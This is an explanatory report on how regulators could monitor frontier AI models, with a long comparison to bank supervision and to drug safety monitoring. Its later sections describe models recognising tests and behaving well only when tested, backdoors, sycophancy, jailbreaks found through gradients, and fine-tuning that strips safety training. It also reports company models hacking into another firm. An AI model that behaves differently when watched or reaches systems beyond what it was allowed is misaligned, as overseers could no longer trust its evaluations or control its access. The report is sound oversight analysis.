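California and New York have followed part of this advice by requiring reports of only a narrow category of incidents and letting members of the public report too. But New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A truthful report could therefore become evidence against the company that filed it. Legal protection would remove this deterrent to reporting, but it would also let some careless companies escape penalties.

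The evidence for the proposal comes mostly from other industries. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow mandate directs scarce staff toward severe and partly speculative harms and leaves common ones such as bias to volunteers. They also concede that reports cannot show the size of a risk without figures on how much people use the model.

### Integration, use and harm

To estimate the risk from an AI model, a regulator needs to know where the model is integrated, how people use it and what harm followed. Different organizations hold these data, for example when a pharmacy's chatbot, built on another company's model, gives a customer wrong advice about combining two medicines.

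| Data | In the pharmacy case | Who holds it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Which model and version the chatbot runs on, with which instructions and tools | The pharmacy or its software supplier; the provider knows its direct customers but not always their products | Very little |
| Use | How many customers ask about combining medicines each week | The pharmacy; the provider may have logs of the requests | Some providers' total user numbers, and a few figures on particular uses |
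| Harm | The customer's hospital visit | The customer, the hospital and perhaps an insurer | Lawsuits and news stories |

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the provider may have no incident or usage data. The transparency reports that California and New York require for new frontier models supply little of it. Developers must list a model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions, but not the products that actually use it or how many users it has.

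OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.3 million people a week, based on the roughly 850 million weekly users ChatGPT had by December. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

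Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figure to test a method for telling whether a product has become more harmful or only more widely used. The analyst first states exactly whom the harm affects, what exposes them to it, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. If exposure rises, the trend is "escalating" when harm per unit of exposure also rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per unit rises and "receding" when it falls. If the data are too weak, the analyst calls the trend "unclassifiable", which is better than treating missing reports as evidence of less harm.

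One paper's test case was conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The paper multiplied estimates of US users by 0.15%, then applied OpenAI's test results on how often its models responded badly.

| US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | about 1.7 times |
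| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | about 0.55 times |

The number of bad responses rose while the risk per conversation fell, so Mengesha and colleagues labelled the trend "mitigating". When they allowed for errors in their estimates, they gave that label a weight of only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". The totals are even less certain because they rely on the assumption that users of every chatbot behave like ChatGPT's. OpenAI also measured bad responses on conversations that it described as challenging, so the true shares may well be lower.

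The same search of the OECD's database found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025, after duplicates and general articles were removed. The database mostly recorded deaths and injuries, so these counts do not measure the same thing as the data from the millions of conversations. But a regulator that relied on the news would have seen four cases in two years and could not have known that chatbots' responses were improving.

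Because the method compares averages over whole periods, it can miss a fault that appears and disappears within one period, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did. It also works poorly for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not report how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Drug methods applied to chatbots

Drug regulators can look for signs that a medicine may be causing harm because the medicine stays the same, somebody knows roughly how many people take it, doctors can recognize most of the harms, and some doctors report them. AI models meet these conditions to varying degrees.

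A capsule of dabigatran from 2014 contains the same drug as one from 2011, but OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o, so reports filed under one product name may describe several products. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is based on the assumption that risk stays fairly stable after release, and that this assumption fails for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Recording the version number may not be enough either, because results can also depend on where a model is used. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine, and in the company's offices an improved setup did much better than the first. That setup then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*.

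A large advantage of studying models, though, is that an analyst can repeat a reported case many times, which is impossible with a patient's treatment. An analyst who has the old and new versions can put the reported question to each of them 100 times and compare the answers.

For regulators, measuring exposure (how much a model is used) is less of a problem than getting access to the data. A provider's servers can log every request, whereas a prescription record doesn't show whether the patient took the pills. But regulators have to agree on what to count, because one request may produce a single sentence while another may keep an agent running overnight, and these carry different risks.

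AI harms are much harder to recognize than drug side effects. A woman who loses money to a cloned voice cannot tell which model produced it, and a patient who follows a model's bad advice may blame the illness. There is also no agreed list of AI harms comparable to the medical dictionary that EMA's coders use. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs across thousands of conversations is one incident or thousands.

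Reporting is probably the weakest condition. Most drug side effects go unreported, even though doctors see the patients and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. Chatbot users often have no professional who could report a problem for them, and the downstream firm may see no reason to tell the provider. Automated monitoring cannot entirely replace human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents.

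Another problem with the proportional reporting ratio is that the market has few products. ChatGPT received roughly 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI services in 2024 and 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If its share of reports were similar, it would dominate the comparison group for every other chatbot, and a fault in ChatGPT could hide the same fault in a rival. Coding reports in standard terms, removing duplicates and reading the cases would be much easier to carry over to AI models. Statistical comparisons of a model with its earlier version are likely to work better than comparisons with its competitors.

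### When reports rise from 40 to 90

Suppose that a provider updates its chatbot, and weekly reports of dangerous medical advice rise from 40 to 90 while use grows by 20%. (All these numbers are invented.) The rate ratio compares reports per unit of use after the update with reports per unit of use before it:

$$\frac{90/1.2}{40}=\frac{75}{40}=1.875$$

Reports per use have risen by nearly 90%, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase. If the reports are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one is about 1.3 to 2.7.

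If the regulator does not know how much use has grown, it has only the raw ratio of 90 to 40, which is 2.25. The same reports are then compatible with very different conclusions:

| Growth in use | Rate ratio | Reports per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | More than doubled |
| 20% | 1.875 | Up by nearly 90% |
| 50% | 1.5 | Up by half |
| 125% | 1.0 | Unchanged |
| 200% | 0.75 | Down by a quarter |

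The length of the period helps narrow the range. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, an average of about 2% per week. A 125% jump in usage within a week or two of an update would be extraordinary, so the regulator could reasonably suspect the update even without exact figures. If the reports had taken a year to rise from 40 to 90, usage growth at that pace would bring the rate ratio down to about 0.8, which would suggest the product had become safer.

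Total use can also be the wrong denominator for an incident rate. For example, a provider might advertise an update as good at medical questions, and those questions might then grow by 125% while overall use grows by 20%. If cases of dangerous medical advice also grew by 125%, the rate per medical question would be unchanged, even though the rate per total use would rise.

Even a correct usage figure doesn't show how willing people are to report problems, which was also the difficulty with dabigatran. Suppose that users reported 4% of dangerous answers before the update, so that 40 reports represented 1,000 dangerous answers. If a news story about the chatbot then raised the reported share to 7.5%, 90 reports would represent 1,200. Dangerous answers would have grown by 20%, in line with use, and the update would not have changed their rate.

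An analyst could check whether the increase began with the update or with the news story, and whether complaints about unrelated faults rose too. If the provider had released the update to some users first, the analyst could compare those users with the rest over the same days. The best check would be to ask both versions of the model the reported questions. All but the first of these checks need data from the provider or access to the model.

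### Who reads the reports

Those 90 reports need several kinds of analyst. Someone must code them and merge the duplicates. A pharmacist or doctor must judge whether each answer was dangerous and could have caused the harm described. An evaluation specialist must reproduce the answers, and a statistician must work out whether the rate has changed. If the work takes two hours per report, one fault in one product would occupy nearly five full-time staff for a week. A different fault, such as helping users hack, would need a different subject expert.

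AI can do some of the sorting. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model decide which database entries matched their questions, and on two of the questions its decisions fell within the range of disagreement among human reviewers. They call this a sanity check because two questions are too few to show that the model is as reliable as people. They also found human inspection useful for complicated harms.

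California's and New York's laws don't guarantee that anyone will read reports from the public. The statutes require each state's office to review the reports that developers file, but provide only that it "may" review those the public submits.

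## How bank supervisors see inside the firms they oversee

Bank supervisors look for problems by reading a bank's internal reports, questioning its managers and testing its records, even when nothing appears to be wrong. The state offices that collect AI incident reports learn of a problem only after a developer or a member of the public has noticed and reported it.

In banking, *regulation* means writing the published rules that banks must follow. *Supervision* means overseeing particular banks, with rights to non-public information and discretion to demand changes that no rule spells out. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank (the Fed). Its supervisors check that banks comply with the rules, but they can also act against "unsafe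 or unsound" practices that break no rule. Oversight of a bank's soundness is usually called *prudential supervision*.

Tarullo notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Much therefore depends on the supervisors' judgment.

### Why rules are not enough for banks

Nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing as an environmental agency can measure a factory's pollution, so the rules set limits on things that inspectors can measure, such as capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Tarullo, a law professor and former Fed governor, argues that supervision is needed because a bank can obey such rules and still defeat their purpose.

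One example concerns credit lines, which are promises to lend when a customer asks. Under the first international capital rules, a line of more than one year counted at half its value and a shorter one did not count at all. With the 8% minimum then in force, a bank needed

$$\$100\text{ million}\times 0.5\times 0.08=\$4\text{ million}$$

of capital for a $100 million line lasting 13 months, and nothing for one lasting 11. Banks responded by offering many lines of just under a year. The public could not see this, but two New York Fed supervisors did and wrote about it. Regulators later imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" lines with an informal assurance that they will honor them. Those lines do not appear in the formal reports to regulators, so somebody has to find them inside the bank.

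Banks are also hard to judge from outside. A balance sheet shows how much a bank has lent but not how carefully, and bad loans may be repaid on time for years until the economy weakens. A bank can move money into a new kind of lending much faster than a manufacturer can build a factory, and depositors can withdraw their money just as fast. Insured depositors have little reason to check on their bank, and one bank's failure can spread to others.

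Close supervision is expensive, but the largest banks are few. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, the eight largest US banking groups had $16.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, nearly half the total for all the firms the Fed supervises. The 3,316 community banking organizations had $3.1 trillion between them. Supervisors follow the largest banks all year and typically examine small ones periodically. Frontier AI developers are also few, which is one reason some researchers propose supervising them in a similar way.

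### A year at a large bank

Suppose a large bank relies more and more on deposits from a single industry. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, which describes the program for the largest banks as of 2023, supervisors start the year by pooling what they know about each bank's risks and planning which topics to examine. The bank does not see the plan. Eisenbach and colleagues report that there is often more work than the staff can do, so the plan also sets priorities.

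The bank sends supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors can ask for any other report or data the bank produces, and they particularly want reports written for its executives and directors, because these show what the decision makers knew. Lee Reiners, a New York Fed examiner in the early 2010s, checked every day how much a bank's deposits had risen or fallen and flagged large movements by single clients, according to Marketplace's *Who are bank examiners, and what do they do?*. Examiners also checked from time to time which industries the depositors came from, which would reveal the invented bank's problem.

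Supervisors also hold regular meetings at every level of the bank. The head of the team meets the chief executive and the board, financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, and risk specialists meet the bank's risk managers and internal auditors. Supervisors may ask several managers the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem. A typical question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A supervisor could have asked OpenAI this about launching the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

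Examiners who can read a bank's documents can check what its staff tell them. Marketplace describes how Michael Stevens, an Iowa state examiner in the 1990s, wondered why a bank was so eager to foreclose on a commercial lot after a few late payments. The banker said the bank was simply tired of the borrower, but Stevens had already found a drawing that showed the bank's new building on that lot.

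If the invented bank's deposits look worrying, supervisors can examine its *liquidity*, its ability to meet withdrawals and other payments. They write a memo listing the questions to answer, then send the bank a letter requesting documents. They interview managers, test individual transactions and write up their conclusions, including any disagreements within the team. Experienced supervisors from elsewhere in the program then challenge the proposed findings, often by comparing them with similar problems at other banks. The bank gets the results only after this review, at a meeting and in a formal letter.

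Some examinations are *horizontal*, meaning they cover the same topic at several banks. Such an examination could show whether the invented bank's dependence on one industry is unusual.

In 2014, the New York Fed had the equivalent of 189 full-time staff working on the largest firms. They spent only about 30% of their time on examinations and the big cross-bank programs. About 60% went to routine monitoring and other duties, and the rest to closer, less formal looks at particular issues.

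### Findings and restrictions

If the examination shows that the invented bank has no workable plan for losing those deposits, the Fed can issue a *supervisory finding*, a formal notice that the bank must correct a weakness. An ordinary finding is called a "matter requiring attention", and one for an urgent or more serious weakness is called a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank then proposes a remedy and a timetable, and supervisors follow its progress.

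Eisenbach and colleagues counted the actions against the largest firms under the New York Fed's supervision from January 2011 to November 2014, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Action | Number | Does the Fed publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | No |
| Memorandum of understanding or similar confidential agreement | 20 | No |
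| Formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order | 20 | Usually |

Banks were slow to fix the problems that supervisors found. The 680 ordinary findings that supervisors had closed by November 2014 had stayed open for an average of 1.4 years. Another 660 were still open and already 1.7 years old on average, so the true average was longer.

When a bank does not fix a weakness, supervisors can escalate to a memorandum of understanding, which often restricts what the bank may do until the weakness is fixed, or to a formal order, which has legal force. A bank that breaks a formal order can face fines, limits on its growth or a requirement to sell parts of its business. Supervisors can also go straight to a severe measure. They have indirect leverage too, because banks need approval for mergers and tend to fix problems faster while an application is pending.

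After 1863, federal supervisors could close a national bank that broke the law, but they had few milder penalties. Closing a bank deprived local businesses of credit, so supervisors often tolerated violations. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and fines in 1978. A regulator whose only penalty is drastic may rarely be able to use it.

The Fed has recently made findings harder to issue. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) allows examiners to issue one on safety grounds only if a weakness has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank left it alone. Examiners can make nonbinding observations about lesser shortcomings. The memo treats a large outflow of cash within a short time as a clear case of significant harm. An examiner at the invented bank could therefore easily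 show that losing the deposits would be serious, but would also need evidence that the loss was likely enough to count as a significant probability.

A bank that identifies a weakness itself and promptly starts to fix it normally receives an observation instead of a finding. This gives banks a reason to be candid, much like the legal protection that Gailmard and colleagues propose for companies that report AI incidents.

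The Federal Reserve counted 121 open findings at the eight largest banks at the end of 2025, or about 15 per bank. In February 2026 it began reviewing existing findings and closing or downgrading those that did not meet its new principles. It posted another version of its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) on September 24.

Guynn and Williams want examiners to spend less effort on procedures and documentation and more on material financial risks. Tarullo agrees that supervisors can burden banks with unnecessary demands, but expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders stop examiners from addressing hidden weaknesses. A higher threshold for supervisory action is a problem because poor controls usually come before the losses, when the probability of harm is hardest to estimate.

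### CAMELS ratings

US supervisors summarize their view of a bank in a CAMELS rating, which usually follows an annual examination. They score six components from 1 (best) to 5 (worst):

| Component | What examiners judge |
|---|---|
| Capital | Whether the bank has enough of its owners' money to absorb losses |
| Asset quality | How likely borrowers are to repay |
| Management | How well directors and executives run the bank and control its risks |
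| Earnings | Whether profits are adequate and likely to last |
| Liquidity | Whether the bank can meet withdrawals and other payments |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much changes in interest rates and prices could hurt the bank |

Supervisors also give the bank an overall score from 1 to 5, using their judgment rather than averaging its scores in each area. The bank in this example might have plenty of capital and good loans but a poor score for liquidity.

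A bank with poor scores pays more for deposit insurance and needs permission to change its directors or senior managers. A bank whose overall score is worse than 2 does not count as "well managed", a status that a banking group needs to combine ordinary banking freely with investment banking.

The Fed rates the parent companies of the largest banks under a separate system that covers capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. In November 2025 it voted 5 to 1 to change that system's threshold for "well managed", according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. The share of large institutions with that status rose when the change took effect in January 2026. The increase came from the new definition, so it is not evidence that the banks had become safer.

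### Why supervisors keep their findings secret

Ratings and most findings are confidential, mainly to avoid causing bank runs. David Cotney, a former Massachusetts commissioner of banks, told Marketplace that if people learned supervisors were worried about a bank, some would move their money elsewhere, and the bank would fail if enough of them did. Confidentiality also makes it easier for banks to hand over sensitive business information.

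The secrecy extends to some serious measures. When a banking group is no longer well capitalized or well managed, it must sign an agreement with the Federal Reserve and get permission for certain new activities. The Fed generally does not publish these agreements because they would reveal the ratings behind them.

As a result, outsiders can see very little of what supervisors do. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 1,540 actions in the New York Fed's count were of a kind the Fed normally publishes. Tarullo explains that the public usually sees how a bank was supervised only after it has failed. Since 1991, the supervising agency's inspector general has had to investigate each failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. Most of those banks were small, because governments have tended to rescue large ones. The investigations of Silicon Valley Bank and two others that failed in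 2023 gave the public essentially its first look at how larger banks are supervised.

Investigating only failures also gives a skewed picture, because when supervisors persuade a bank to change course and it survives, nobody outside can tell that they helped. Congress has trouble judging whether supervisors are too lenient or too strict, and even their own superiors find their work hard to monitor.

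In December 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) released a staff manual on supervising the largest banks, to improve "transparency and public accountability". The published version omits some confidential material and does not show how supervisors treated any particular bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) discloses a little more about individual banks. It publishes the extra capital it requires of each large bank based on its annual review, but keeps the underlying scores confidential.

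Only firms whose customers can all demand their money back at once are in danger of a run, so in other industries the case for secrecy has to be based on trade secrets, security and the wish to keep companies cooperative.

### Dedicated teams

Each of the largest US banks has its own team of supervisors. In 2014, the New York Fed's teams, a few of which oversaw large insurers and other nonbanks, had 8 to 21 members and averaged 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity, added an average of 9 people per firm. Under the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), each firm still has a dedicated team that "owns" the relationship with it, and specialists who work across banks must coordinate with that team.

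The Fed planned to cut the supervision division of its Board in Washington from nearly 500 authorized posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). This is the closest recent staffing figure, but the bank teams work largely for the regional Reserve Banks, so it doesn't show their current size.

The ECB directly supervises more than 100 of the euro area's most important banks. Each has a *joint supervisory team* that combines ECB staff with supervisors from the national authorities. An ECB official leads the team and generally does not come from the bank's home country. This brings in people who know the local market and language while making it harder for a government to protect its own bank. But coordination is harder because the team's members work for different employers.

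A team that spends years with one bank learns how it works, but may also start to see things the bank's way. This is one way *regulatory capture* can happen, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. The Fed therefore moves team members to another bank after at most five years, with some exceptions. From 2000 to 2014, the heads of the New York teams stayed for an average of 2.3 years. Such short terms probably protect their independence, but a new head must often learn a complicated bank from scratch.

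### Working at the bank or from a distance

Reiners and his colleagues worked at the banks four days a week, which gave supervisors easy access to managers and to the banks' computer systems. Once they could reach those systems remotely, the New York Fed started moving its teams back to its own offices, partly so they could compare notes and partly to keep them independent. The share of their working hours spent at the banks fell from roughly 90% in the preceding decade to about 55% in 2014.

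The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has traditionally based examiners permanently at the largest ones, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. The ECB's teams also work mainly from a distance, and separate inspection teams visit the banks. Remote supervisors can still read almost everything, so their right to the information matters most, but they lose some chances to overhear a worry or ask a quick question.

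### Who pays for supervision

Banks pay for much of their own supervision. The OCC is funded mainly by fees from the banks it oversees, and larger banks pay more. The ECB also recovers its supervisory costs through annual fees. The Fed instead covers its expenses mainly from interest on its investments. It also charges the largest banking groups for supervision, but passes the money to the US Treasury.

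Fees can give an agency a steadier income than a budget that politicians vote on every year, and they spare taxpayers the cost. They can also create a conflict of interest if firms can choose their supervisor. A US national bank can switch to a state charter, and the OCC then loses that bank's fees. A large euro-area bank cannot leave ECB supervision as easily.

### What supervisors leave to the bank

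Even a team of 20 cannot check every loan at a bank with more than a trillion dollars in assets. The Fed's supervisors assess the bank's capital and liquidity for themselves, but otherwise they mostly judge how well the bank identifies and controls its own risks. They examine only a selection of the underlying loans, trades and deposits.

At the invented bank, examiners would ask whether risk managers track deposits by industry, whether the board has set a limit, and what happens when the bank exceeds it. They might then check a sample of accounts or look closely at the bank's *stress test*, an estimate of how it would cope in a crisis. If the test assumes that depositors in one industry will not all withdraw their money at once, it may be far too optimistic. Fed examiners reviewed such deposit assumptions at large banks in the second half of 2025.

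This approach makes supervisors dependent on the bank's account of itself. They receive too much material to study in detail, so they read management reports mainly for changes. A flaw in the bank's risk model can mislead both its executives and its supervisors. Tarullo points out that such a flaw can also lower the bank's capital requirement, since some requirements for large banks depend on the banks' own models.

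Comparing banks can help supervisors catch such errors, because a bank with an overly optimistic model may stand out from its peers. But Guynn and Williams told the Fed's large-bank programs to stop these comparisons, known as horizontal reviews, unless a senior official decides that a particular review's benefits outweigh its costs.

The Fed has also changed how it closes findings. Examiners used to check a repair themselves after the bank's internal auditors had approved it, and kept the finding open if the repair seemed unlikely to last. Under the April 2026 memo, examiners rely on the internal auditors' check if they consider it satisfactory and the audit department effective, and they may not test whether the repair lasts. If it later fails, they can issue a new finding. This saves time for examiners and banks, but makes the quality of the bank's internal auditors much more important.

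## What access to a frontier model and its developer has to include

A bank supervisor can ask for almost any report that a bank produces, but AI regulators have no comparable settled practice. "Access to a model" can mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy of the model's trained weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access. *Black-box* access lets an evaluator question a model and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings or a limited ability to retrain it, and *white-box* access gives full access to the inner workings. They consider information about the model and time for testing separately from depth, because a company can provide one of the three freely while restricting the others.

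### From ordinary queries to the weights

Suppose again that a chatbot seems to give more dangerous medical advice after an update. A regulator could ask for any of the following, listed roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest:

| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether the chatbot now gives dangerous answers to the reported questions | How many people ask such questions |
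| Versions without refusals or filters | Dangerous knowledge that the safeguards hold back | How often the safeguards fail in ordinary use |
| Records of reasoning and outputs | What the chatbot told people, including cases nobody reported, and some clues to why | Whether anyone followed the advice |
| Usage and monitoring data | How many medical questions came in before and after the update, and how often filters stepped in | Whether the answers were right |
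| Internal test results and staff interviews | What changed, what the company knew and when | Problems the company never looked for |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Abilities that a little retraining could bring back | How likely anyone is to retrain the model |
| The weights | Where inside the model a fault arises, and weaknesses that questions miss | Who uses the model, and for what |

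Ordinary user accounts are poorly suited to testing a model. Companies limit how many questions an account can send, so evaluators may not collect enough answers for a firm result. Companies also run *classifiers*, separate programs that screen questions and answers, so a harmless reply may come from a classifier rather than the model. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, and for the ability to turn the classifiers off. They can then tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or has been prevented from revealing it.

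Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The raw text might show that a chatbot had identified a dangerous interaction between two medicines and recommended them anyway. This text is a clue rather than proof, because it may not match the model's actual reasoning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the explanations language models give for their decisions tend to have this defect.

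According to *Beyond Training* (2026), four AI vendors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already record the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in each request and its response. A regulator that required these records could expect the vendors to comply soon. But token counts don't show what a request was about. To sort requests by subject, a person or software has to read them.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company built and tested a model, such as its methods, code, training data and internal findings. The amount of detail varies widely. At the low end, OpenAI once gave the evaluation group METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, as Charnock and colleagues note. At the high end, a company could hand over full reports and transcripts of its tests, which would let an outsider check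 whether the tests were sound. Interviews can also reveal doubts that nobody wrote down, as they do at banks.

Fine-tuning matters most when customers can retrain the model or download its weights. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. With the weights, or equivalent access to a model on the company's servers, an evaluator can also study *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while answering, and *gradients*, which show how small changes would alter the result. Gradients let a computer search systematically for questions that make the model fail.

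The most useful kind of access depends on what the regulator is investigating, and it is not always the deepest. For the medical chatbot, a regulator would learn most from the old and new versions, a record of what changed, the number of medical questions and a sample of real conversations. The weights would add little. They are more useful for finding out what a model could do for somebody determined to misuse it, or whether it has a hidden fault that normal questions never trigger.

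### The argument about query-only audits

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models could do little more than put questions to the models, read the answers and study limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that this access was not enough for a rigorous audit.

They argue first that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which questions matter, so they easily miss rare failures and *backdoors*, faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The results also depend on how auditors phrase their questions, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without correcting the underlying flaw. Auditors who see only the finished product can't study the model apart from its filters. When they find a fault, they can't trace its cause, and the developer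 may train the model on the failed examples while the problem persists elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. The auditor can look for examples by querying the model, but finding none is weak evidence that it doesn't, because another phrasing might produce one. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a simple program to guess from them whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If no such program can tell, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can't be tailoring its answers to them. If a program can tell, the auditor learns less, since a model may represent a user's politics without using them in its answers.

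Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open model, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed models. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that outsiders could get some of the benefit without white-box access to the model they were testing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on queries. It argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, works regardless of the system's design, and is easy to repeat. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may not be sufficient. Querying the live product also lets a regulator test the model, filters and instructions together, as users encounter them.

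By the rule of three, an auditor who only reads a model's answers needs about 3,000 harmless ones in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. With *log-probabilities*, a grey-box tool that measures how likely the model is to choose each next token, the auditor can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous sentence directly, even if the model never produces it during the test. Dangerous advice can take many forms, so log-probabilities reduce the need for sampling but do not remove it.

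Charnock and colleagues think companies could safely give outside evaluators grey-box access now, along with detailed descriptions of their internal tests. Their case for white-box access is less certain, because how much it would add at the frontier has to be extrapolated from open models. White-box methods have been best at exposing harmful behavior in those models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

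Outside evaluators can be short of time as well as access. They had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed for technical reasons.

### Models that recognize a test

Query-based tests depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. This is no longer guaranteed, though *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as if it were. Charnock and colleagues report that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in testing, the evaluators at Apollo Research were concerned that the model might have recognized the tests.

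A simple calculation shows what this does to a result. Let $r$ be the rate of dangerous answers in ordinary use and $q$ the share of test questions that the model recognizes as tests. If it always behaves well on those, the test will show a rate of

$$r_{\text{test}}=(1-q)\,r.$$

Suppose the true rate of dangerous answers is 1%, and the model recognizes 90% of the test questions and answers those safely. The measured rate is then 0.1%, so in 10,000 questions the evaluator sees about 10 dangerous answers instead of 100. Asking 100,000 questions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The evaluator can't reliably correct for this without knowing $q$, the share of questions the model recognizes.

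Records of real use largely avoid the problem of models detecting tests, because the people in them really were asking for help. A regulator could also use these records to build better tests, by taking a sample of past requests, removing the personal details and putting them to each new version, so that the test looks much like ordinary work. This is harder with agents, because the evaluator must also recreate the files, websites and tools the agent was using, and any flaw in the imitation may reveal the test.

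Records of real use can't replace tests, because they show only what people have already asked the model to do. They don't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has tried to use.

### Where the records run out

The most informative records are also the most private, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and companies give them confidential documents. Under some business contracts, the provider keeps no records of a customer's requests. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that developers have a commercial incentive to offer less monitoring or shorter retention than their competitors, since customers may prefer it. A legal minimum for monitoring and retention that applied to every provider would remove that incentive, but it would also reduce privacy.

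Several techniques reduce the exposure of users' conversations. A provider can have software check each conversation as it happens and keep only those that a precise filter flags. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes such a system for models that cloud companies host, but expresses doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them, could reveal patterns of use without exposing the content. All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A filter for bomb-making requests, for example, would not have flagged GPT-4o's flattering answers.

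A provider that deletes the content can still record how much its system is used. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording the retention policy and enough data to show when a system was used and on what scale. A regulator would then at least know what share of use it cannot examine. The customer may also have records. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) finds that a firm using a hosted model can often log the questions, answers and tool calls that pass through its own systems, although it cannot see the model's internals.

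Anyone, including a regulator, can fully examine an open-weight model, but nobody has a complete record of how people use the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes ways to trace such copies. Developers can train a model to give its name and version when asked, or they can hide a watermark in its weights. Researchers are also working on ways to tell whether one model is a retrained version of another. These methods can identify a copy that somebody has found, but they can't count the copies or their users. Cloud companies could look for unusual patterns of computing, such as a customer running a model for days to search software for security holes, but this wouldn't detect a person asking a model on a laptop for medical advice.

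Models that a company uses only internally may be its most capable and have wide access to its systems, but they have no outside users to complain about them. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. To oversee internal use, a regulator needs to know which models are running, what they can reach and what the company's monitors have flagged.

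The EU's Code of Practice partly covers models before their release. Signatories' risk frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using, as well as those on sale, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must also run lighter tests at set points during development. But the Code mainly requires the full risk assessment just before release, and a company could use a model internally for months before then.

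Frequent updates also make evidence outdated, and business customers may be unable to see what the provider has changed in a hosted model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation before release. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year. Evaluating each for 20 business days would have taken 100 days, or about 40% of a working year.

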